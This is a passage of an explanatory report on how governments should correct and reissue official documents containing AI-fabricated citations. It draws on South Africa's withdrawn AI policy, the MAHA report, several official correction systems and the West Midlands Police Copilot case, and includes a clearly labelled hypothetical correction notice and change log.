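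Trust was the stronger reason for withdrawal. Malatsi admitted to MPs that nobody at the ministry had individually verified the references, according to ITWeb, a South African technology news site. As with ENISA's reports, the department also needed to know how the AI edit had changed the rest of the text. Johan Fourie, an economic historian who helped News24 with the check, predicted that doubts would spread from the references to "the credibility of the entire document". The lack of checking was more damaging because the document itself called for vigilant human oversight of AI.

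Withdrawing the draft also had few legal consequences. UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) quotes the department's statement in the Gazette that the draft was "a point of departure" and not a strict indication of the final policy. No one had rights or money under it. Even so, the formal steps took weeks. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reports that the Cabinet approved the withdrawal on June 5. The minister's notice followed on June 12 and withdrew the draft "in its entirety effective from the date of publication", according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The notice inviting comments therefore stayed formally in force for 47 days after the minister had announced the withdrawal, and the deadline for comments passed two days before that notice ended.

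### The rewrite and the missing second consultation

The department used the withdrawn draft as the basis for a new version, which its own staff would write. It appointed seven unpaid experts, chaired by Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand, to advise them. The panel assesses the draft's policy positions and the evidence for them, identifies sections to revise, expand or remove, and recommends published sources to replace the fictitious ones. At the end, it gives an opinion on whether the new text reflects its advice.

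This is a better design than asking staff to find new footnotes, because the panel can recommend dropping a proposal that has no good support. But the terms of reference that Mzekandaba lists do not include comparing the text before and after the ChatGPT edit. ITWeb reported a related complaint from MPs, who felt that the department's presentation dwelt on remedies and did not explain what had gone wrong. They also asked why a small panel was advising instead of a wider meeting of interested groups.

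The timetable has since slipped. In May the department planned to send the new draft to the Cabinet in November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027, according to Dludla (2026) in *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal*. By September Malatsi was promising only that the Cabinet would have it by the end of the financial year in March, as Schutters (2026) reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. The public will not see the draft until the Cabinet approves it for comment, which will not happen before March 2027, according to Whitehead (2026) in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*.

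Officials were still rewriting the policy on November 24, 2026, seven months after its withdrawal, and no new draft or consultation had followed. The officials told MPs that they had no mandate to brief them, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026).

The false references explain only a little of this delay. At the rates used earlier for ENISA's footnotes, one person could look up all 67 references in under six hours and read the sources in another 22. The department could have suspended the consultation, checked everything within a week or two and reopened it with a corrected draft. It chose to reconsider the policy as well. *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported in July that the government will now provide guidelines and leave individual sectors to write their own AI strategies.

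Withdrawing the draft has left South Africa without a specific AI policy for now. Under the original schedule, the government would have adopted the policy in 2025/26 and published guidelines and rules for high-risk uses the following year, according to DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The law firm also saw the withdrawal as an opportunity, because the draft had faults that correcting the references alone would not have fixed. For example, it left open who would pay for the insurance fund and who would count as an "AI professional".

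### When to reopen a consultation

A consultation only works if people know what the government proposes and why. False references mislead people about the reasons. For example, a university might support an insurance fund because a cited study appears to show that such funds work elsewhere. If the study doesn't exist, the university has given its support on a false basis, even though the proposal has not changed.

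How much to reopen depends on what the check changes:

- If only incidental references change, the government can publish the corrected draft, write to everyone who has commented and extend the deadline by at least the time lost.
- If the evidence behind a particular proposal changes, it should invite new comments on that proposal, including from people who have already responded.
- If the proposals themselves change, it needs a new consultation on the whole draft.

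South Africa's rewrite belongs in the last group. Someone who commented in April on a central regulator's powers may find that the new draft has a different structure. The department plans to invite comments again after the Cabinet approves the text, which is the right remedy, although late.

Comments on the old draft can still be useful. A hospital's description of how it uses AI remains true whatever happened to the draft's reference list. The department could keep such submissions, tell the senders it has them and ask whether they want to change anything. It should not count support for the old draft as support for the new one. It would also have helped if the department had said, during the 47 days between the announcement and the Gazette notice, whether it was still accepting comments, because organisations still writing responses faced a formal deadline for a draft the minister had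 disowned.

### Whether the substance survives

HHS and the South African department offered the same defence, that the errors were in the citations and the substance was intact. An HHS spokesperson said that staff had corrected "minor citation and formatting errors" and that "the substance of the MAHA report remains the same". The argument has several premises, and they are not equally strong:

1. The errors are confined to the citations.
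2. A false citation does not make a claim false.
3. Other good evidence supports the claims.
4. The conclusions follow from those claims.

If all four are true, new citations are enough to repair the document.

Only a full check can establish whether the errors are confined to the citations. In the MAHA report, they were not. The commission misdescribed real studies in the text itself, and officials rewrote sentences when they removed the fabricated sources. Dropping the 25–40% asthma estimate was a small but substantive change. In South Africa, the department said the errors were confined to the citations before it had finished checking the references.

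The second premise is true, since a footnote doesn't change the rate of anxiety among teenagers. But this shows only that a claim with a false citation may be true. Readers of an official report want to know whether the claim is true, and the citation was supposed to be their reason for believing it.

So the argument depends on the third premise, which someone has to test claim by claim. The anxiety figures pass. The asthma estimate failed, since officials deleted it, and the claims about therapy and recess fail as long as their new sources don't support them. An agency can't establish the premise for the whole document by citing one or two claims that passed.

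Whether the last premise holds depends on which claims still have support without the faulty sources. The MAHA Commission's general conclusion that many American children have chronic illnesses does not depend on the Farber study. Its section on children taking too much medicine is more open to challenge, because the fabricated sources on asthma and drug advertising both concerned medication, as did the misused review of antidepressants. An agency can withdraw a single chapter if the defence of the report as a whole fails for that chapter.

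### Sources found afterwards

A replacement source can mislead readers even when it supports the claim, because a citation is partly a statement about how the author reached that claim. If an official wrote the sentence in April and found the study in May, the sentence can't have been based on the study. The new footnote falsely implies that it was, and presents a guess as a finding.

A source chosen because it agrees with the claim is also weak evidence for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 independent studies bear on a question and that each has a 10% chance of appearing to support a claim that is in fact false. The chance that a search turns up at least one supporting study is

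$$1-(1-0.1)^{20}\approx 0.88$$

If the claim is true, and each study has a 60% chance of supporting it, the search will almost always succeed. It is nearly as likely to succeed if the claim is false, so for someone who began at 50%, finding a supporting study raises the probability that the claim is true to only about 53%. The same study would raise that probability to 86% if it had been chosen without knowing its result.

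A claim can be well supported even if the evidence for it was found after it was written. Researchers often start with a hunch and look for evidence later. If a careful survey puts the rate of adolescent anxiety symptoms at 21%, the MAHA Commission's range of 20–25% now has good support, regardless of how the Commission arrived at it. Deleting a true and useful statement because its first footnote was bad would leave readers worse informed.

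Both sides are right, but about different claims. The reply supports the claim that around a fifth of adolescents had anxiety symptoms, but not the claim that the commission reached its conclusions by reviewing the evidence, which is how the commission had advertised its report. New footnotes can't make the second claim true, because a commission that had started with the studies might have found different problems to write about. An agency can keep individual findings that later sources support, but it should stop presenting the original report as the product of an evidence review.

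The objection is much weaker when the decision is open again. South Africa's new draft can rest on the sources the panel recommends if the department is willing to drop proposals that those sources don't support. If the department has already settled on the proposals and is looking for references to attach to them, it will repeat the original mistake, even though the articles will be real this time.

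### When a replacement citation is acceptable

A replacement citation is acceptable if it meets all of these conditions:

- Someone other than the author of the claim has read the source and recorded the passage that supports it.
- The source covers the same people, period and measure as the claim, or the office narrows the claim to match.
- The office looked for evidence against the claim as well, preferably starting from a systematic review, and gives a fair account of what it found.
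- No later figure or recommendation still depends on a number from the fabricated source.
- Readers can see that the office added the source after publication.

By these standards, the KFF report was a good choice for the anxiety figures, though the statement that girls had significantly higher rates needs separate support. The 2006 advertising study is usable if the sentence citing it gives the age of the data and attributes the belief to the researchers who held it. Farber's study could support a claim about overprescription in one Texas programme from 2011 to 2015, but not about asthma care in general, and Farber pointed out that doctors also underprescribe these drugs. None of the MAHA replacements met the last condition after the White House removed its notes on the changes.

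Sometimes the search finds nothing suitable. Cuijpers told NOTUS that there is no evidence that psychotherapy works better than antidepressants in adolescents. If that is right, more searching won't help, and the office should delete the claim and then reconsider every recommendation that relied on it.

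## Writing the notice and keeping a record of versions

Someone who holds an old copy of a document should be able to tell from the correction notice alone whether anything they used has changed. The issuing body therefore has to include six things:

- *What was wrong, and where.* The notice gives the page and number of each faulty reference and the kind of fault. The old wording appears beside the new, in the notice itself or in a linked change log.
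- *How the error came to light.* The office names the finder, if the finder agrees, and explains how much of the document its staff then checked. "A reader reported one reference and we checked all 120" is much more useful than "following a review".
- *Whether anyone used AI.* The office names the tool, the parts it worked on and the evidence for this.
- *The effect on the conclusions.* The office lists the figures and recommendations that changed, and those it rechecked and kept.
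- *Who is responsible.* The body that issued the document answers for it, whoever drafted it. Readers also need an address for further reports.
- *The date and version number*, for both the old text and the new.

The notice should say whether AI was used, which is easy to leave out. ENISA admitted to reporters that it had used AI but did not say so in its revised threat report, whereas Deloitte added a disclosure to its Australian report. If an office can't establish whether AI produced the references, the notice should say that. "Human error" is not an adequate explanation, because pasting in a chatbot's references without checking them is also human error.

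### How four official systems handle corrections

Departments manage their own pages on GOV.UK, the British government's main website. The site's guidance, *Write change notes*, requires editors to write a short public description of what they changed when they remove misleading guidance, add something users need to know, or update a document that ministers have presented to Parliament. The site emails these notes to subscribers and sometimes shows them on the page. The guidance gives "Guidance updated" as an example of a bad note, and "References edited" in ENISA's log is just as vague.

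Editors don't need to add a change note when they fix typos or broken links, unless the link is crucial to what users have to do or know. This is a loophole for fabricated citations, because an invented web reference looks just like a broken link. An editor who deletes one as a dead link without adding a change note has probably followed the rules.

A department can also withdraw or unpublish a page, as *Retire outdated content* explains. Withdrawing leaves the text at the same address under a banner, while unpublishing removes it and sends visitors to another address. Neither suits a report with fabrications very well. According to *Withdraw or unpublish standard content types*, the button for withdrawing reads "no longer current government policy/activity", and "published in error" is available only for unpublishing. A department that wants to keep a faulty report readable therefore has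 to choose the label for outdated material and give the real reason in the public explanation. The site emails subscribers when a department unpublishes a publication or consultation, but not when it withdraws one. Editors should withdraw a consultation only if a later one directly replaces it, so a British department in South Africa's position would have to leave the page up with an explanation or unpublish it as an error.

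Whoever makes an error in the US *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal of rules and notices, generally has to correct it, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Correcting the Federal Register and CFR*. If the Office or the government printer introduced the error, the agency that issued the document has three months to ask for a correction. If the error was in the agency's own document, as a fabricated citation nearly always would be, the agency must issue a signed correction. The Office's *Federal Register Document Corrections* adds that only the agency's liaison officer can request a correction, so a reader who finds a false reference has to persuade the agency first. The correction is a separate document, and the original stays in the issue where it appeared. These rules don't cover reports that an agency posts only on its own website.

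The Office's rules for regulations also let editors treat a misspelling or a missing full stop as non-substantive if there is only one possible correction and it doesn't change the meaning. A misattributed citation usually passes this test, because the real work has only one set of correct details. A fabricated citation fails because no correct version exists. Someone has to decide whether to delete the claim, weaken it or find another source, and readers should be told about that decision.

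The *Official Journal of the European Union* prints its corrections (*corrigenda*) in a fixed form that gives the place, the word "for", the old text, the word "read" and the new text. The European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission notice* (2024) uses this form to correct page 23 of a work programme on technical standards, which cited a directive on aviation emissions instead of a regulation on sustainable aviation fuel. The correction appeared on October 10, 2024, almost eight months after the original notice. Readers can see exactly what changed, but not how the error arose, who noticed it or whether anything depended on it.

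No EU legal act directly regulates how institutions correct errors in legal acts (Baryń and Kowalski, 2024, *Correction of Errors in Legal Acts of the European Union*), so each has its own procedure. At the Commission, the Secretary-General deals with obvious errors in the original language, and the translation department deals with errors in other language versions (Prieto Ramos, 2020, *Facing Translation Errors at International Organizations*). At the European Parliament, a committee examines the draft corrigendum, which then passes unless a political group or enough members ask for a vote within 24 hours of its announcement (European Parliament, 2023). The Council gave member states eight days to comment on corrections to the Greek text of a cybersecurity regulation (Council of the European Union, 2026, *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments*).

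If the Commission's lawyers find that an error affects the substance, the Commission must adopt a *correcting act* through a procedure similar to the original's. Its preamble explains why the correction is needed. In a 2018 correcting act that Baryń and Kowalski discuss, the Commission admitted that it had repealed the wrong acts and that this had disturbed the market. A report that has lost the support for a recommendation needs the same kind of explanation, as well as the "for" and "read" lines.

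EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also combines each act with its later changes in a single consolidated text, which has no legal effect of its own. Under EUR-Lex's *Consolidation methodology*, a corrigendum applies from the day the original act was published, so the corrected wording looks as if it had always been there. That may suit a law whose correct wording should apply from the start, but it would be a bad model for a report, because readers need to know which wording was online on the day they quoted it.

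The United Nations sometimes replaces a whole document and adds only a footnote, "Reissued for technical reasons", a practice other bodies should avoid. Prieto Ramos found that the UN withdraws the original, so nobody can trace the changes without further investigation. The first French version of a 2005 working group report said that certain items were marked in accordance with the rules, where the English had "not marked". The reissue added the missing "not", but Prieto Ramos could show this only by comparing the new text with an old copy from cached web pages. The United Nations' *Editorial Manual* offers a better method, a numbered list of corrections with entries such as "For 2004 read 2006".

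### The IPCC's error protocol

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, adopted a protocol for errors after wrongly stating in a 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers would melt by 2035. Under the IPCC (2011) protocol, staff can correct only errors that the authors could have avoided with the information available at the time, a category that includes fabricated citations. The IPCC's *Error Protocol* page asks anyone reporting an error for the publication, chapter, page and line. These details are a good template for a government complaints form.

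The current leaders of the relevant IPCC working group decide whether a report of an error deserves action, and then consult the chapter's lead authors. If the authors agree that they made a substantive error, they usually draft an *erratum*, a statement of the correction, for the leaders to approve. If the authors disagree, a small review group examines the passage. If that does not settle the matter, the IPCC's chair appoints at least three independent experts.

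When even that fails, the chair signs a "Contested Erratum", a public statement that someone has alleged an error and that the IPCC can't resolve the matter for now. Governments could use something similar when, for example, a ministry and its contractor disagree about whether a study supports a claim. Readers are better off knowing about the disagreement than waiting for it to end.

Before posting an erratum, the leaders must also consider whether the error affects the Summary for Policymakers, the short version written for governments. A government office should likewise consider whether an error affects its press releases and executive summaries, since many people read nothing else.

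The protocol's weakness is that it is slow. If the authors dispute an error, the IPCC has two months for each of four steps: appointing the first review group, getting its answer, appointing independent experts, and getting their proposal. These steps can take eight months in total, plus the time needed for the decisions between them. The IPCC posts errata only after the process ends, and it tracks open cases on a protected website. Eight months may be reasonable for resolving a dispute about what a study shows, but it is too long for checking whether the study exists.

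| System | Who decides | What readers get | Whether the old text stays available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK | The department that owns the page | A change note, or a banner with an explanation | Yes after withdrawal, no after unpublishing |
| *Federal Register* | The agency for its own errors, the Office for processing errors | A separate correction | Yes, in the original issue |
| *Official Journal* | The institution or institutions that adopted the text | A corrigendum or a correcting act | Yes, though the consolidated text has only the new wording |
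| IPCC | The working group's leaders, with the authors | An erratum, sometimes with a short explanation | The protocol's principles leave this open |

### When a new file replaces the old one

Many government reports are published as PDFs on a website, outside any official journal. If an office uploads a new PDF at the same address, as the White House did with the MAHA report, existing links lead to the new text and the old version disappears from the site. Readers then need an archive to find the old version. In Britain, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK content retention and withdrawal policy*, the National Archives collects records from public bodies under the Public Records Act and periodically takes snapshots of GOV.UK. A department that unpublishes a page it published by mistake does not have to ask for the snapshot to be removed.

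Archives are only a fallback because snapshots can miss short-lived versions. If an archive saves a page once every 30 days, a version that is online for five days has a 1 in 6 chance of being saved, and one that is online for five hours has about a 1 in 144 chance. Records law may require an office to keep the old file, but readers can't ask for it unless they know it existed.

An office can avoid all this with almost no effort by giving each version its own file name and address and listing them all on one page. It can also save each version in a public web archive on the day of release. For contentious documents it could publish a *checksum*, a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing even one character will almost certainly change the code, so anyone can test whether their copy matches the official one.

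### Removing a faulty text or keeping it marked

The main argument for taking a faulty text down is that people will go on using it. Journals normally leave retracted articles readable, and researchers continue to cite them. *Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science* (Schneider, Woods and colleagues, 2021) collected the evidence. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who fabricated data, had 58 papers retracted. The top 20 received 102 citations after retraction, and 78% of these treated the work as sound. After two prominent Covid-19 studies were retracted in 2020, *Science* examined 200 papers and found that more than half of those citing the studies did not mention the retraction. In 2026, Retraction Watch headlined a report on newer research "Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates".

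These findings show that marking a text doesn't stop people from using it, but they don't show that removal would work better. Many retracted papers had no mark on the publisher's site or in the PDF, so researchers who cited them may never have seen a warning. Removal also doesn't affect copies people have already saved. Someone who checks a saved copy against the official page and gets an error message will probably assume the website has been reorganised.

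People who applied for a grant or answered a consultation may also need the old text to understand what happened to them, or to prove what the document contained at the time. Researchers and journalists need it to judge whether the office has described its errors fairly.

In most cases the office should keep the old version but make it hard to use by accident. The notice and the corrected version should go at the report's usual web address, with a link to the old version. The old version should carry a warning on every page, because people share single pages and screenshots. Removing the old version makes sense when following it could be dangerous, as with an invented drug dose, or when it exposes personal data. Even then, the office should leave the notice in place and list the false statements that others may have repeated.

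### A specimen notice and change log

The hypothetical ministry's report on night buses has 120 references, and a reader can't find reference 14, the article by Harlow and Meade. Checking all 120 takes one person about 50 hours at the rates used for ENISA's footnotes. The ministry finds seven faulty references. Its main conclusion, that the buses are affordable, comes from its own accounts and still holds. But one of its five recommendations relied on the figure of 4,000 jobs, so the ministry has to rewrite part of the report as well as its footnotes. Its notice might read:

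> **Correction to *Night Buses and Work*** (Ministry of Transport, September 28, 2026). Version 1.1 replaces version 1.0 of March 2, 2026. We have removed our estimate that night buses would create 4,000 jobs. Please do not use it. It relied on an article that does not exist, and we have found no other evidence for it. We have also withdrawn Recommendation 2, which depended on it. Our other four recommendations do not depend on any of the faulty references and have not changed. Seven of the 120 references in version 1.0 were faulty. Three were to works that do not exist (14, 31 and 58), two gave wrong details for real works (62 and 77), and two were to real works that do not support what we wrote (90 and 103). The change log shows every change. A reader, Ana Ruiz, told us about reference 14 on September 14. Staff who had not worked on the report then compared all 120 references with their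 sources, finishing on September 25. An official used an AI chatbot to draft chapter 3, and references 14, 31 and 58 appear in the saved chat. We therefore checked every figure and quotation in that chapter and found no other errors. We know of no AI use in the other chapters, but our drafting records for them are incomplete. The ministry is responsible for these errors. The director of research approved the report without a full check of its references. Please send further corrections to the research office. Version 1.0 is still available, with a warning on each page.

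The change log follows the *Official Journal*'s "for" and "read" format and adds a reason for each change. All entries below are for version 1.1, dated September 28, 2026.

| Page | Reference | For | Read | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | "Night buses will bring 4,000 jobs" | Deleted | The figure relied on a fabricated citation |
| 22 | 14 | "Night buses raise youth employment, which would mean 4,000 jobs" | Deleted | Fabricated citation, no other evidence found |
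| 23 | 14 | Chart of new jobs by district | Deleted | The chart used the same figure |
| 24 | 31 | "A third of night workers have no car" | "In 2024, 29% of night workers had no car" | Fabricated citation; the ministry's travel survey, added after publication as reference 121, gives 29% |
| 29 | 58 | "Other cities report similar results" | Deleted | Fabricated citation |
| 34 | 62 | *Bus Studies* | *Transit Notes* | Misattributed citation, claim unchanged |
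| 38 | 77 | "Lindqvist, P." | "Lindqvist, M." | Misattributed citation, claim unchanged |
| 45 | 90 | "Passengers feel safer on night buses" | Deleted | Unsupported citation, as the article covers only ticket prices |
| 51 | 103 | "Frequent buses attract more passengers" | "Frequent buses attract more passengers in the daytime" | Unsupported citation, as the study covers only daytime services |
| 60 | None | Recommendation 2 | Withdrawn | It relied on the figure of 4,000 jobs |

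Seven faulty references led to ten changes because the jobs figure appeared in several places. The ministry keeps the original numbering and marks references 14, 31, 58 and 90 as removed, so anyone who cited "reference 62" can still find it. Version 1.1 therefore has 117 working references, although the numbering still runs to 121. If references 62 and 77 had been the only errors, entries in the change log would have been enough.

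### Reaching people who have the old version

Publicity can reach people who never return to the official page. Schneider and colleagues note that media coverage caused citations to Stapel's papers to start falling before the papers were retracted. But publicity fades, and documents that already used the faulty text stay in circulation.

One of their examples is a fraudulent trial of two blood pressure drugs taken together, which *The Lancet* retracted in 2009. By January 2021 the article had 932 citations, 173 of them from after the retraction. A 2014 review by Cochrane, an organisation that evaluates medical evidence, used the trial's data without mentioning the retraction, and British and Australian clinical guidelines then drew on that review. A doctor reading the guidelines would have had no reason to look up the original trial.

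The ministry should look for documents that cite its report, and then for documents that cite those. It should also search for the phrase "4,000 jobs", because newspapers and speeches often repeat a figure without naming the source. When it writes to the owner of a document, it should quote the affected sentence and suggest a correction. It should start with laws, budgets and guidelines that used a removed claim, because people act on them.

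Library indexes and personal collections are harder to correct. Schneider and colleagues found that many databases did not mark retracted papers, and that old PDFs remained in reference managers, the programs researchers use to store their sources. Some of these programs can warn a user about a retracted journal article. Government reports often lack the notices and metadata these warnings depend on, so the issuing office may have to write to each library and database that lists the report. It should ask them to add the version number and a link to the notice.

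Search engines can take people straight to a file, bypassing the page that carries the warning. Withdrawn GOV.UK pages and their attachments still appear in Google. Before withdrawing a page, editors must therefore add "[Withdrawn]" to the title of each attachment and put a statement or watermark on files such as PDFs. Offices elsewhere can do the same and also ask search engines not to list the old file.

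AI assistants can repeat a faulty report from their training data or from a web search. A notice can't change what a model has learned, so until developers train a new model, the correction can reach users only through search. The warning should be in ordinary text at the top of the page and of each file, because software that extracts text from a PDF may miss a watermark. In the marked old version, the office should add "no such work exists" beside each fabricated reference. Otherwise an assistant may treat the old reference list as proof that the works are real, as ChatGPT did with another journal's web page in Tay's test.

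Researchers have begun to test whether models can identify withdrawn work. In a 2026 roundup, Retraction Watch listed *Do LLMs know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* and a second study with similar findings. Retracted journal articles should be easier to identify than corrected government reports, because Retraction Watch's database records more than 64,000 retractions, while government corrections are scattered over thousands of websites. An office can run its own test by asking several assistants how many jobs the night buses would create. It should ask more than once, since the answers vary, and repeat the test when new models come out. If an assistant still answers 4,000 and cites a web page, the office can ask the page's owner to correct it.

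## When to announce the error

An office can confirm within minutes that a source does not exist. Checking the rest of the document takes days or weeks, and finding out how the source got in can take months. An office can therefore be quick in one respect and slow in another, and four intervals need separate measurement:

- *Publication to first warning* is the time before anyone points out the error, to the office or in public.
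- *Warning to holding notice* is the time until the office tells readers that the document is under review, before the review ends.
- *Warning to corrected version* is the time until readers can get a repaired text.
- *Warning to full explanation* is the time until the office has said what was false, how it got in and how much of the document staff checked.

The time before the first warning depends mostly on readers, since an office can't react to an error that nobody has noticed.

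| Document | Publication to first warning | Warning to holding notice | Warning to corrected version | Warning to full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAHA report | 7 days or less | None | Same day | |
| World Bank report | About 9 months or less | | None, report withdrawn | None |
| ENISA threat survey | 3 months or less | | | |
| Deloitte's Australian report | | | Less than 2 months | Partial, less than 2 months |
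| South Africa's draft AI policy | About 2 weeks | None, but withdrawal within 2 days | None after 7 months | Partial, about a month |
| West Midlands Police report | 38 days or less | None | | AI use admitted after 44 days, inquiry still open after 268 |
| National Academies report | Same day | Same day | 5 days | Partial, 4 days |

A blank cell means the date is unknown. The Deloitte dates come from the news site iAfrica, which gives only the months. It reports that the press raised concerns in August 2025 and that Deloitte admitted the errors and reissued the report in September. The ENISA figure is based on the first entry in ENISA's log, from December 2025.

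Accounts differ on how many times the MAHA report was revised. iAfrica describes a single revision, a few hours after the White House press secretary dismissed the errors as "formatting issues". But the report had already been replaced on May 27, so somebody in the White House knew of errors within five days of publication.

For most readers, the South African minister's prompt warning was more useful than the MAHA report's correction. The minister told the public within two days not to rely on the draft, though the department still has no corrected version after seven months. The MAHA report has the best record in the table if judged only by its corrected version, but officials never explained where the false studies came from.

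### The timetable for journals

Journals retract papers about 2.4 years after publication on average, according to 文 (2026) in *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误*, which cites a story in *Nature*. That figure, from Retraction Watch's database, combines the time before anyone complained with the time the journal took to act. Nobody can separate the two, because journals rarely disclose when they learned of a problem. The average also leaves out papers that journals should have retracted but never did.

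The National Academies' report of November 2026 asks journals to disclose the date of the warning. It also sets targets, summarised on the National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* page, that run from the day an editor hears of a concern. Editors should assess the concern by week 4 and, by week 12, publish a final or interim notice or have a decision in process. Most cases should be over by week 25, though the Academies accept that complex ones will take longer. 文 describes the targets as stricter, with most reviews finished in 12 weeks and nearly all in six months, but the Academies' wording allows a decision to be "in process" at week 12 without readers having heard anything.

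Even so, the targets would be an improvement for journals. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many publishers follow, asks only for a prompt response and sets no deadlines.

The same targets allow too much time for correcting a fabricated citation in a government report. Journal editors often have to obtain raw data, hear from the authors and wait for a university to investigate, but checking whether an article exists requires none of this. At the rates used earlier, three people could look up and read the sources in all 492 of ENISA's footnotes in about nine working days, well before a journal must complete its first assessment.

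Some documents also have a date after which a correction is useless, such as the close of a consultation, a grant deadline, or the event the document is about. The West Midlands Police report in the table went to its readers 13 days before the football match it concerned, so an office following the journal timetable would still have been assessing the complaint when the match began.

### Why a fast fix can come with a slow explanation

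An official can replace a fabricated footnote using the text and a library catalogue. Explaining how it got there requires someone to find out who added it, read old drafts and chat logs, and interview colleagues who may fear for their jobs. Officials also have less incentive to explain the error than to correct it, because a corrected file may end the embarrassment that afternoon, while an explanation can give reporters a second story.

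Some of the delay is legitimate, because a misconduct investigation has to consider intent and blame, and accused people need time to answer. But readers shouldn't have to wait for that to learn that a source is false. The Academies recommend that editors review a paper's reliability separately from any misconduct investigation. Dorothy Bishop, who served on the Academies' committee, told *Nature* that correction and retraction must be kept distinct from misconduct. If colleagues don't treat every correction as an accusation, the person who pasted in the reference has less reason to hide the error.

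But an office can't leave it entirely to a disciplinary inquiry to find out how the error got in. Staff must check more of the document if a chatbot drafted a chapter than if it supplied one footnote. The office therefore needs to know early which tool someone used and on which passages, even if it takes another year to decide whether that person broke a rule.

An institution can also cite a disciplinary inquiry as a reason to say nothing. When The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, asked West Midlands Police why staff had used an AI tool for the report and why nobody had double-checked it, a spokesperson declined to comment because the investigation was continuing. An inquiry may well justify silence about individuals, but it is a weaker reason for silence about facts that the force had already given to Parliament.

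### West Midlands Police and the match that never happened

Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on November 6, 2025. On October 16 the city council's safety advisory group for sports grounds decided, mainly on the advice of West Midlands Police, that no away fans should attend. After a public outcry the group met again on October 24, and the police wrote a report dated October 23 for that meeting. According to the report, Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham United on November 9, 2023.

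There was no such match. West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that day, as Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs at a hearing on December 1 (The JC, 2025).

The false match had been in police files for seven weeks before the report. Guildford (2026), then the chief constable, later gave MPs the dates. On September 5 the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK, and emailed the result to the officer in charge of tactics, who put it in the operational plan. The intelligence manager repeated it to senior officers on September 17. The committee's chair, Karen Bradley, said in Hansard's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban* (2026) that Copilot was not yet authorised for use in the force. Also on September 17, an independent ethics panel happened to ask the force how it would manage access to Copilot,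 and an assistant chief constable replied that a policy already existed.

Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, found in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that the group first decided to exclude the fans eight days before the written report, after spoken briefings that did not include the West Ham match. The report therefore can't have caused that decision, but Cooke added that the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds by then. The report mattered for the second meeting, which the group's chair described as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue".

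The first public warning about the report concerned other claims in it. *The Sunday Times* reported that Dutch police did not recognise the report's account of disorder at a 2024 Maccabi match in Amsterdam. (The MPs' committee dates the article November 22 and Cooke November 23, probably because it went online the evening before the Sunday paper.) The policing minister wrote to the force the next day. West Midlands Police (2025) replied on November 28 that its decisions rested on "robust and credible information and intelligence".

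Three days later Guildford appeared before the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee. He admitted at once that the West Ham match was "completely wrong", which he had learned while preparing over the weekend, and blamed "social media scraping". When the MP Paul Kohler asked whether staff had done an AI search, Guildford answered, "No, not at all." He also told the committee that the error had made no material difference to the document.

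On December 7 another MP, Nick Timothy, posted that five AI-detection tools had judged the relevant text almost certainly AI-generated. That was weak evidence but a good reason to question whoever had done the search. The force instead told The JC (2025) that it had confirmed a "simple internet search", done without AI.

Guildford went further at a second hearing on January 6, 2026, telling the committee, "We do not use AI." He said officers had found nothing in their usual database and had "basically Googled" the last match. When Bradley asked whether that meant Google's AI function, Guildford replied that he had been told it was just a Google search, according to the exchange in Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full* (2026).

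Guildford learned about Copilot on Friday, January 9, while the force was preparing its response to Cooke's inspectors. He wrote to the committee on January 12 to correct his evidence and apologise. UK Parliament's *Football Policing* (2025) lists the letter as published at 8 a.m. on January 14. MPs would have found out that day in any case, because Cooke's findings, dated January 14, included evidence from a police interviewee who had named Copilot and called the match "an AI hallucination".

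Guildford's account of how this happened is plausible. The force's football officer had also searched Google, so anyone who asked only that officer would have heard about Google, not Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) accepts that Guildford did not intentionally mislead MPs. But the committee found that other people in the force knew about the AI use by January 6, and it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out after MPs had asked him about AI in December.

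His claim that only one element of the report was wrong was also false. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies, including the West Ham match. The report said Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river. Dutch police told the inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown there by a pro-Palestinian group. The report also said 5,000 officers were deployed in Amsterdam, but the Dutch counted 1,200. The Dutch had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris, and Guildford called the figure a "professional assumption".

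The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the false claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot, but did not publish a list of them. Other false claims may have come from the force's video meeting with Dutch commanders. Nobody can now establish what the Dutch said there, because the officer who took handwritten notes typed them into an email eight days later and threw the originals away.

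After the letter came out, Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood told Parliament on January 14 that she had no confidence in Guildford. In Hansard's *West Midlands Police Debate* (2026), she called the hallucination "deeply embarrassing" at best. Guildford retired with immediate effect two days later, according to the Associated Press's *British police force chief behind decision to ban Maccabi fans* (2026). The JC reported that his temporary successor, Scott Green, paused the use of Copilot across the force.

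The explanation is still incomplete. In August the police watchdog, IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating Guildford, three serving officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has told Guildford, one of the officers and the staff member that they may have committed gross misconduct. These notices are not findings, and the investigation may end without disciplinary proceedings.

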